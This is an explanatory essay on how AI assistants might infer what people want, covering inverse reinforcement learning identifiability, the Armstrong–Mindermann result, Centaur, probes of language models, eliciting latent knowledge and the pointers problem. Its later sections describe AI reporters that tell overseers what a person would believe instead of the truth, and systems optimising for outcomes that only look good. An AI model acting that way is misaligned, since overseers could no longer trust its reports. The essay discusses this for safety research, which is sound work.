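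| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designers call correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, none of whom may fare worse than under inaction | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

An assistant that judges outcomes only by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward function would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

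A privileged reward function could describe what Bob would want under ideal conditions, but the designers would still have to choose those conditions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a "true reward function" covering all of a person's changing selves exists, and think we could not access it in practice even if it did.

The strongest example changes the story of Bob's case but keeps the states and rewards exactly the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or leave her alone, which lets her become tired again. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but when energized she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can give both answers.

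A fuller world model would contain the facts that distinguish the two cases. Perhaps Bob acquires false beliefs, while Diana is only getting over a low mood. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete. But the designers would also need a bridge principle, a rule that false beliefs discredit a judgement and that low moods do too, perhaps to a lesser degree. People disagree about that rule, and some would say that tired Diana has a right to be left alone.

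Even with θ in the state, someone still has to decide which version of Bob to serve. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has picked an objective, one can rewrite the whole problem as an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward by including the full history in the state. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of which wants count.

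### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are constructed and ask what people construct them from. Their answer is reasons and values. Knowing that Maya prefers the train says little about whether she would prefer a ferry. Knowing that she cares about emissions, likes a view and hates airports says much more. They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

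- **Evaluate.** Maya judges each option separately by each value that matters to her, such as its emissions, its speed and how pleasant it is.
- **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against each other, in a way that can depend on the context, and ranks the options as far as she can.
- **Decide.** She acts on the ranking, even if it has gaps.

People mostly construct preferences in the middle stage. Her concern about emissions could be stable for years while the weight she gives it depends on how late she is or who is paying. This would explain why the students agreed on which wine was better but not on what it was worth.

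Someone who thinks preferences are hidden facts can point out that the evaluations are latent variables too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an AI could in principle infer people's values by working backwards from their decisions through the three stages, but they expect decisions alone to be too little evidence and suggest using what language models have learned about evaluative words. The disagreement is then more about whether what is in Maya's head adds up to a reward function than about whether any of it can be inferred.

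A single reward function may not be able to represent a person's preferences if some of their values resist comparison. One example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but it would probably leave the person just as torn. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

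An assistant could add "unsettled" as a third hypothesis about Maya. Suppose it assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to low emissions, 0.4 to speed and 0.2 to unsettled, and assumes that an unsettled traveller takes the train half the time. With the earlier numbers for the other two hypotheses, her train ride lowers the probability of "unsettled" to about 0.18, while a long run of trips split evenly between train and plane would push it towards 1. The assistant would then have nothing left to learn about her ranking, but it still wouldn't know which ticket to buy.

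Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assistant should fall back on what people expect of a good assistant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, develops this idea by calling for "thick" models of value that separate enduring values from passing preferences. Such a model would still have to tell the two apart, and Bob and Diana show how hard that can be. The good-assistant standard is easier to apply in Maya's case, since most good assistants who knew she was torn would tell her what each ticket involved and let her choose.

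## Whether behaviour can reveal an objective

Even if Maya has a settled objective that no question or advertisement will change, her assistant could fail to find it, however many of her trips it watches. A latent variable is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value for it, and objectives usually aren't identifiable from behaviour alone. How much this weakens the claim that objectives are just another latent variable depends on which values remain possible and whether other hidden facts have the same problem.

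### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which an observed way of acting is optimal. These functions always include a constant one, which gives every outcome the same reward. If Maya cares about nothing, taking the train is as good as any other choice, so no booking can rule out that she cares about nothing.

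A choice model can exclude this case. Under the Boltzmann rule, an indifferent traveller picks at random, so nine train rides in ten trips would be good evidence that Maya is not indifferent. Other rivals are harder to remove. Suppose the train is worth 4 to her and flying is worth 5, but to fly she must first set out for the airport. Reward function A gives 0 for setting out and 5 for the flight. Reward function B gives 3 for setting out and 2 for the flight. Both add up to 5, so a traveller who enjoys heading for airports behaves exactly like one who only wants to arrive. The general form of this change is potential shaping:

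$$R_B(s,a,s')=R_A(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where Φ can assign any number to each state. Here Φ is 3 at the airport and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. Whatever Maya gains on entering a state, she gives back on leaving it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data leaves open. They treat a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. Two reward functions belong to the same class if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, since even unlimited data from that source could not tell them apart. A later decision is likewise a function $g$ of the reward function. The ambiguity is harmless for that decision if

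$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any reward function with the same best actions |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person takes each action | Potential shaping, and how a step's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | The scale, some potential shaping, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
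| Error-free comparisons of short stretches of events | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the ranking of single steps |
| The same comparisons with Boltzmann errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons that contain errors reveal more about a person's objective than comparisons without them. If Maya always chooses the train, we learn only that she prefers it, but if she mistakenly chooses the alternative one time in ten, we can infer from that rate how strongly she prefers the train. This works only if her errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and Skalse and colleagues note that people's errors rarely do.

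Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the assistant plans in the environment where it watched Maya, but it can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a landslide closes the airport road, so that setting out only brings Maya back home, where she can still catch the train. Under A, setting out gains her nothing and she should take the train, for a total of 4. Under B, each attempt is worth 3, so ten attempts followed by the train are worth 34. An assistant that had learned B would keep sending her towards an airport she can't reach.

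B goes wrong because it rewards setting out. If it rewarded reaching the airport instead, Maya would lose those 3 points because of the landslide, and A and B would still agree. But rewards for results are also ambiguous. Suppose a train is late one day in ten. A traveller who gets 5 from a punctual train and −5 from a late one averages 4, and so does a traveller who gets 4 either way. If the train starts running late half the time, the first traveller's average falls to 0 and the second's stays at 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change, a learned reward function of this kind can give that action any average reward.

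According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), rewards for actions are identifiable only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is", so better statistics will not remove the ambiguity. But watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can fix the rewards up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues proved in 2021, a result Rawat and Rust report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever its choice surprises the person, the person demonstrates what it should have done, so the machine learns from tasks in which its current guess about the rewards fails.

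Economists more often assume part of the answer. In a model with ten situations and two actions in each, behaviour supplies ten independent probabilities, but there are twenty rewards to find, as well as beliefs and patience. Fixing the reward for one action in each situation leaves ten rewards to infer from ten probabilities. Lee and colleagues (2026), in a study that Rawat and Rust describe, inferred what readers of serialized fiction value by assuming that giving up on a story is worth zero. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve. The data cannot confirm either assumption, though both sound reasonable. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit behaviour perfectly while giving false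 rewards and false predictions about new policies.

Some recent work aims for less than recovering the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would produce approximately the same responses to other players. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, observe that rewards which fit the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new setting. A designer therefore needs a further rule to choose among them, and Lazzati and Metelli propose a kind of average.

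### When the planner is unknown too

All these methods assume a choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. To make inferring $R$ as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely and can therefore predict what the person would do in every situation.

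Without an assumption about the planner, every reward function $R$ fits an observed policy π, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. The observer therefore learns nothing about the reward, and a machine acting on a guess about it has no useful guarantee. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual approach is to apply Occam's razor, which gives simpler ones more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair $(p,R)$ by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running any candidate pair produces π, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum.

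| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise |

On the second line, Maya wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, while on the third she fails at every step. The pair that most people would accept must contain more information, such as how much a social security number changes what she will pay for a keyboard and how much of that change is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this pair is more complex but do not prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the wrong pairs because they are simpler.

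A second result concerns the reasonable pair itself. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)=\pi.$$

A competent person who wants $R$ acts the same in every situation as a person who wants $-R$ but always chooses the worst action for achieving it. The second description is hardly longer than the first, because it adds only two minus signs.

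For Maya, let $R$ be 1 for the train and −1 for the plane. If she is competent and wants low emissions, she takes the train with probability 0.9. If she wants high emissions but reliably picks the worse option by her own lights, she also takes it with probability 0.9. Suppose her assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the first explanation. After $n$ train rides,

$$\frac{P(p,R\mid n\text{ trains})}{P(-p,-R\mid n\text{ trains})}=\frac{0.99\times0.9^n}{0.01\times0.9^n}=99.$$

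A competent Maya who wanted speed and had not heard of a strike would take the train with probability 0.1, so each ride multiplies the odds against that explanation by 9. Ten rides multiply them by about 3.5 billion but do not change the odds against the perverse explanation.

A preference for simplicity may work slightly better here than the theorem suggests. Each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability, so if two minus signs add ten bits, the competent explanation starts about a thousand times more probable. But a different programming language could shrink or reverse that gap, and the shorter pairs in the table would still have higher priors.

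The Scientist AI also favours short theories. This preference would not make its forecasts of Maya's bookings worse, since all these pairs give the same forecasts. It might make the AI's probability that she wants low emissions less accurate, unless something other than her bookings distinguishes the pairs.

### Whether only objectives have this problem

A reductionist can answer that every science has rival theories that fit the same data. No observation refutes the theory that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories, but geologists dismiss it because they give it a low prior probability. An assistant can dismiss the theory that Maya is perverse in the same way.

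The critic replies that nobody needs to settle the geologists' case. Two theories that agree about all future observations usually recommend the same bridge or the same medicine, whereas the two theories of Maya recommend opposite tickets. If $q$ is the probability of the competent explanation, and 1 − $q$ that of the perverse one, the expected value of booking ticket $a$ for her is

$$q\,R(a)+(1-q)\big(-R(a)\big)=(2q-1)\,R(a).$$

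The assistant should book the train if $q$ is above one half and the plane if $q$ is below it. If $q$ is exactly one half, the assistant has no reason to prefer either. Watching Maya cannot change $q$, so the prior alone determines which ticket the assistant buys.

The critic is right about the stakes, but there are other hidden facts of this kind. An anaesthetic might abolish pain, or it might paralyse patients and erase their memory of the operation while letting them feel everything. Patients would lie still and wake without complaint either way, yet a surgeon should use the drug only if it abolishes pain. Few people would conclude that there is no fact about whether the patient suffered. So the reductionist can still claim that wants are facts while accepting that even unlimited behaviour might not reveal them.

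An anaesthetist could look for other evidence of pain, such as the brain activity that normally accompanies it. The reductionist says we can likewise look for other evidence of objectives, such as behaviour in varied settings, speech and biology. This evidence helps more with some errors than with others.

Observing a person in varied settings reveals errors that depend on the setting. If Maya picks whatever a booking site lists first, a researcher can reorder the list and see her choices change, but must still decide that this is an error. Varying the setting cannot rule out the perverse explanation, because a planner that reverses every reward does so in every setting. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasize that this ambiguity differs from the older ones, some of which disappear when a researcher observes a person in enough environments.

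How much Maya's speech reveals about her objective depends on how far her perversity extends. Suppose she says that she wants low emissions. If she is perverse only when booking and tells the truth 95 per cent of the time, a Maya who wanted high emissions would say this with probability 0.05. Her statement then raises the odds for the competent explanation from 99 to 1,881. But speaking is also behaviour, and if the perverse Maya is as bad at saying what she wants as she is at getting it, she is just as likely as the competent Maya to say she wants low emissions, and the odds stay at 99.

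Evolution can't by itself rule out the perverse explanation, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and both explanations imply the same behaviour. Animals that reliably pursued the opposite of what they needed would have died, but this favours the competent explanation only if people's wants roughly match what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals are roughly those of evolution. A weaker assumption, that hungry people usually want food, would be enough to reject the perverse explanation of eating. That assumption is very safe, but it is about wants as well as behaviour.

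They call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The anaesthetist needs a similar assumption, because researchers could find the brain activity that accompanies pain only by trusting that people who report pain usually feel it. This greatly weakens the claim that objectives are unique. It also means that a designer who leaves out the normative assumptions cannot expect a large dataset of behaviour to replace them.

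### Inferring wants and errors together

With such assumptions, joint inference can work well. In experiments by Baker and colleagues (2017), people watched a hungry student walk past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, find a Lebanese truck there, and go back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that the student was hoping for a third truck, a Mexican one, even though it appears nowhere in the scene. Baker and colleagues' model reaches the same conclusion from this one path. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* states the general principle that anyone who knows two of a person's belief, desire and action can predict the third. The student's path supplies only the action, so the model has to infer both the belief and the desire, using its priors and its assumption that people act efficiently.

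De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that uses this approach to give advice. It keeps a joint posterior over the reward parameter and a bias parameter, here $k$:

$$b'(\theta,k)\ \propto\ \pi^H(a^H\mid s,a^R,\theta,k)\,b(\theta,k),$$

where $a^R$ is its latest piece of advice. In one test, simulated tourists chose among 100 sights for a day trip. About half the tourists had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Without a model of the bias, an assistant could mistake such a refusal for dislike of the sight. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred the bias was giving significantly better help than versions that assumed everyone had it or nobody did.

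In a second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make while over- or underestimating demand. They earned 123.7 on average alone and 185.5 with advice from an assistant that didn't know in advance what they valued or how they erred. The best available result was 187.6, earned by a machine that knew their true reward function and made the decisions itself.

These results strongly support the reduction in practice, but the experimenters had removed the hardest ambiguity. They simulated people with the same kind of choice model they gave the assistant, and the assistant's list of possible biases did not include pursuing the opposite of what one wants. De Peuter and Kaski say that their experiments did not test errors in the model of the person, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. They also cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) that biases can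 make behaviour more informative about rewards, but that a wrong model of the biases can lead to poor inferences. For example, an anchored tourist who accepts a distant sight anyway must want it very much, but only an assistant that knows about the anchoring can infer this.

A wrong model of how people decide may also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method still returns a well-defined reward function when people do not decide in the way it assumes, but that function need not be theirs. This can matter surprisingly little at a large scale. According to Rawat and Rust, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a 360-million-parameter model to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely and are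 fairly good at it, so the assumption that they are nearly rational is close to true. That assumption is less safe for choices that people find hard or often regret, which are also the choices they would most want help with.

### Looking at the program

An observer who could see how a person reaches decisions would have more evidence than behaviour alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker against Bob. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet, and two reward functions that are exact opposites for this hand could explain why. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards.

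Alice's decision procedure would show which explanation is right. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But to tell which procedure she uses, an observer must first identify the part of her brain that represents her chance of winning, much as one would have to find the right variable inside a trained network.

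Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a formal rule for reading a utility function off a program. The rule measures a program's intelligence relative to a utility function $U$ by how rarely other programs do as well. Draw a policy π′ at random from a distribution that favours simple ones. If policies that serve $U$ at least as well as program $G$ are very rare, then $G$ is very intelligent with respect to $U$. The rule combines this with a preference for simple utility functions:

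$$P(U\mid G)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\ge \mathbb{E}_{G}[U]\,\big]},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, and the expectations average over what might happen in the world.

Suppose that Maya's decision procedure is such a program, and that only one random policy in a million would serve her supposed concern for emissions and comfort as well as she does. If the utility function for that concern takes 12 bits to describe, its score is 1,000,000/4,096, or about 244. A constant utility function might take 1 bit, but every policy serves it equally well, so it scores 0.5. The reverse of her supposed concern takes perhaps 13 bits, and nearly every policy serves it at least as well as she does, so it scores about 0.0001. Few policies satisfy a utility function that rewards doing exactly what Maya does, but it takes about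 as many bits to describe as her program, so the two effects roughly cancel and it scores at most about 1.

The rule rejects the constant, perverse and perfectly satisfied explanations because it assumes that an objective is something the program is unusually good at achieving. This normative assumption about the planner is short, general and fairly plausible, and it does not require people to be perfectly rational. Nobody can compute the scores exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so the rule is closer to a definition of an objective than to a method for finding one.

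The rule can also classify a consistent error as something the person wants. Suppose that adding "and prefers whatever the booking site lists first" to Maya's utility function makes it 10 bits longer, which divides its score by 1,024. If policies as good as hers are ten thousand times rarer under the longer function, the score still rises almost tenfold, and the rule would count the habit among the things Maya wants.

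## Whether a learned world model contains the right variable

An observer who could read Maya's decision procedure would know more than one who saw only her bookings, but an assistant is more likely to have a trained network that predicts those bookings. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts well, and nobody labels any of them "Maya wants low emissions". Even if the network predicts her bookings perfectly, it may contain no variable that represents this preference, or it may contain one that nobody can find.

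### Predicting choices without naming a want

In a simple version of Maya's case, there are no strikes, the prior odds are even, and she takes the train with probability 0.9 if she wants low emissions and 0.1 if she wants speed. A model with an explicit θ would compute a posterior and predict her next booking from it. But the prediction depends only on how many more train trips than flights she has taken, so a lookup table could replace the calculation.

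| Train trips minus flights | Posterior for low emissions | Predicted chance of the train next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A network could learn the first and last columns without computing the middle one. Anyone who knows the choice model can still recover the middle column, because the posterior equals (prediction − 0.1) / 0.8. A good predictor of Maya's choices therefore contains the information about what she wants, even if it has no variable for it. But interpreting that information requires an assumption about how her wants affect her choices. Someone who thought that Maya reliably picks the opposite of what she wants would read the same column as the probability that she wants high emissions.

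Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on data from 160 psychological experiments, written out in ordinary language. The data cover more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

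Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training and tested Centaur on them. It beat specialized cognitive models in all but one experiment. The geometric average of the probabilities it gave to people's choices was about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. It also beat Llama on a familiar task with a new cover story, on a gambling task with a new number of options, and on logic questions, which were not in the training data. Some of the specialized models contain an explicit utility function, but nobody built one into Centaur, so accurate prediction does not seem to require a designer to set aside a variable for preferences.

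Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would no longer have predicted people's choices well. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the cognitive models on all four tasks. Similarly, a model could predict Maya's bookings fairly well by assuming she will repeat her last one, without representing anything she cares about.

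Shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and replaced what participants had seen, and the results of their choices, with placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and left them worse than chance, so the models were using the content of the tasks. Even so, Oh and Gobet say that such models "commit to no mechanism" and that their main use is to estimate how predictable people are. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

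Representing what a person wants explicitly may be more useful when circumstances change. In Oh and Gobet's tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did clearly better on new experiments. *Inferring the Unspoken (2025)* studies agents that must infer a user's preferences from demonstrations and apply them in a different setting. Agents that first put the preference into words, such as "the user goes to the sink before using the knife", were much more likely to include the right step in their plans. The hard part was naming the preference correctly, which Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models of its kind, did for only about 63 per cent of preferences between options and 52 per cent of preferences about the order of steps.

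### Goals inside language models

Researchers can look for a variable inside a network by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict some fact from the network's activations. *They Infer What You Meant (2026)* reports a probe for the intention behind a user's message, tested on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on an eighth pair. On the new phrasings, a classifier that only counted words scored 48 per cent, which is chance level, while the probe scored well above chance. The model's activations therefore contain information about what a user means that does not depend on particular words.

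*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models (2026)* comes closer to finding a θ. The experimenters fitted a utility function to a model's choices between tasks and trained a probe to predict those utilities from activations. The probe also predicted the utilities of other characters that the model played. It normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order flipped when the model played an evil character. This suggests that the model has a common scale for how good something is according to whichever character it is playing. It remains an open question whether the model also uses that scale for Maya, whom it describes but does not play.

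There is more evidence about how models represent other people's beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separately decoded what a character in a story believed and what the reader knew. Irrelevant changes in wording disrupted the representation of the character's belief but hardly affected that of the reader's knowledge. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies parts of a network that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world, whether the representation is a character's false belief or an outdated photograph. This gives some support to the hidden-facts view, since the network seems to handle facts about minds and photographs in the same way. Goals may still work differently, because a goal that doesn't match the world is unfulfilled,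 not false as a belief would be.

A variable can also look like a preference without being one. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations (2026)* examined how a model represents users from written profiles of their tastes. The representations formed well-separated groups, and editing a profile moved its representation smoothly. But for 1,500 users whose past reviews showed a favourite genre, the groups reflected the vocabulary of the profiles and matched the genres no better than chance. An engineer who labelled one group "crime fans" would have been wrong about most of its members. A probe trained on the genres might still have found them in the representations, because grouping picks up only the most prominent differences.

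### What Maya wants and what she would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, even if the network contains the right information and the designers add a component to answer questions about it, the answers may be about something else. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, using a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show. A thief could make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. If the predictor forecasts the false picture for the right reasons, it must represent the tampering somewhere, and the problem is getting it to report the tampering.

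The obvious method is to train a "reporter" on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. At least two reporters would pass this training perfectly:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and puts their values into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

A direct translator, which reports what the world model represents, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video, give different answers only when the video would fool a person. Nobody can label those cases correctly. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

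In Maya's case, the two reporters correspond to two different variables. After her train ride, the probability that she wants low emissions was 0.776. In the staff survey, she would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.5 if she really wanted speed. Therefore

$$P(\text{says low emissions}) = 0.776\times0.95+0.224\times0.5\approx0.85.$$

When asked whether Maya wants low emissions, a direct translator would give a probability of 0.776, and a simulator of her survey answer would give 0.85. If she always answered frankly, both would give 0.776, so training on frank people cannot distinguish the two.

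It is harder to check a reporter on Maya's wants than on the diamond. Christiano and colleagues chose a question about a physical fact, which somebody could settle by opening the vault, but designers can never observe Maya's wants directly.

Christiano and colleagues also consider choosing between the reporters by how they work. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the translator only has to locate the answer in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the simulator's size depends only on the person, so translation could become more complicated than simulation as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from ours. A penalty on computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Even this could fail if a person's answer is easier to predict than the truth. If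 Maya's company praises green travellers heavily enough, her survey answer can be predicted without working out what she wants.

### Giving the variable a name

The Scientist AI is partly an attempt to get around this problem. In his talk on the design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio notes that a variable in a conventional probabilistic model gets its meaning from labelled examples, which do not exist for hidden causes. A variable in the Scientist AI gets its meaning from the sentence that names it, so the Predictor can answer questions about statements it has never seen, much as people understand new sentences made of familiar words.

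A variable named "Maya wants low emissions" could still mean something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that shared wording will fix its meaning, because the same words name the latent fact and appear in the contextualized records of what people claimed. A single meaning that fits all the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements compresses the data best, and a hidden second meaning would add description length. Suppose the variable really meant "Maya would say she wants low emissions when her employer is listening". It would predict the staff survey well but not her anonymous answers, her private holidays or her complaints to friends, and the model would need a separate explanation for each.

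This argument works well against crude substitutes but less well against a subtler one, such as "people who know Maya well would say she wants low emissions". That variable takes about as long to describe, explains nearly all the same records, and would go wrong mainly where everyone who knows her is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that the best predictor might not use our concepts at all. They imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to anyone's preferences. It would still predict what individuals say, so a human simulator could answer every question about what they want.

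Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its latent variables in words, and that those statements must contribute to the predictions. A plausible explanation unconnected to the real computation would therefore make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. They acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because a network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. When asked after the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. Bengio expects it won't, but could not completely rule it out.

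Bengio and colleagues propose testing the meanings with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said. A human simulator could pass the first three kinds of test, since Maya would also answer consistently in French. The pairs are more informative. If the Predictor gave "Maya wants low emissions" and "Maya would say she wants low emissions" the same probability even in the staff survey, it would probably have confused what she wants with what she would say. Probabilities of 0.776 and 0.85 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the first could still be the probability of some third variable.

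As a fallback, Bengio argues that the system need not reveal everything as long as its confident answers are true. A guardrail can then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. But the Predictor should rarely give a confident answer about what anyone wants, so for such questions Bengio would have it report a range for the posterior probability. With enough computation, it can get that range right. The range then accurately describes what the model infers about the variable, but this helps Maya only if the variable represents what she wants.

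### Wants about things that may not exist

Even a perfect translation of Maya's words may leave the assistant without an objective. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the reason in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are latent variables in a person's own model of the world. If $Z$ stands for them and $u$ for the person's utility function, the person picks the action $a$ that maximizes

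$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{person's model}}\big[u(Z)\mid \text{observations},a\big].$$

The machine's model has different variables, $X$, from the person's, $Z$. To serve the person, the machine needs a function that turns $X$ into $Z$, and there may not be one. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing the machine does can make them happy.

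Ordinary concepts can have the same problem. Suppose Maya wants to keep "her emissions" low, and the assistant can book her a seat on a scheduled flight or order a shuttle that would otherwise stay in its depot. Her share of the flight's total emissions is 200 kilograms, but adding one more passenger increases that total by only 10. The shuttle would carry only her and emit 40 kilograms. The shuttle is better if "her emissions" means her share, but the flight is better if it means the emissions her trip adds that day. Maya may never have distinguished the two, so the assistant could know every physical fact about both trips, and everything she has ever thought about them, without knowing which quantity she wants to keep low.

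In Wentworth's view, this leaves the machine without a good option. If it uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes about the world, and if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may be undefined. Asking people to rank pictures of possible outcomes does not help much. A person may rank two worlds equally because the pictures do not show a genocide happening in one of them, and the machine may learn that people mind mass killings only when they appear in the news. A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would select options that look good to people, whether or not they are good.

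The original assistance game avoids the pointers problem because its designers define the reward on states already in the machine's model. A Predictor can represent "this person wants ghosts to be happy" as a true statement. The problem arises when a machine has to turn such a fact into a reward for states of the world, so it is not evidence against treating wants as facts about people.

Many concepts translate well. Wentworth points out that an AI with a very different model could still recognize trees as a recurring pattern, because it can learn about other trees by examining one. Any good model of the world will probably contain the concepts that help predict it. The hardest concepts to translate are those that people care about but use less for prediction, which may include fairness and dignity.

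### Values in Maya's own model

In 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that a person's values are latent variables in the person's own model, and that the person infers them from felt reward. On this account, Maya learns what she values in much the same way as the householder learned about the rain.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she values slow travel. She takes a night train and enjoys it. Her probability of enjoying it was 0.8 if she values slow travel and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the probability that she values it rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. Then she remembers that her boss rang during the journey to promote her. If the call made her equally likely to enjoy the journey whether or not she values slow travel, her enjoyment is no longer evidence, and the probability returns to 0.5.

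This explains how people can be wrong about what they value, and why asking them may not be enough. Maya's answer is her current estimate, and a machine with a record of the phone call she had forgotten could have a better one. This account also avoids defining what a person wants as whatever activates the brain's reward centre. A drug that made every journey feel wonderful would not make journeys valuable to Maya, because the drug would explain the feeling.

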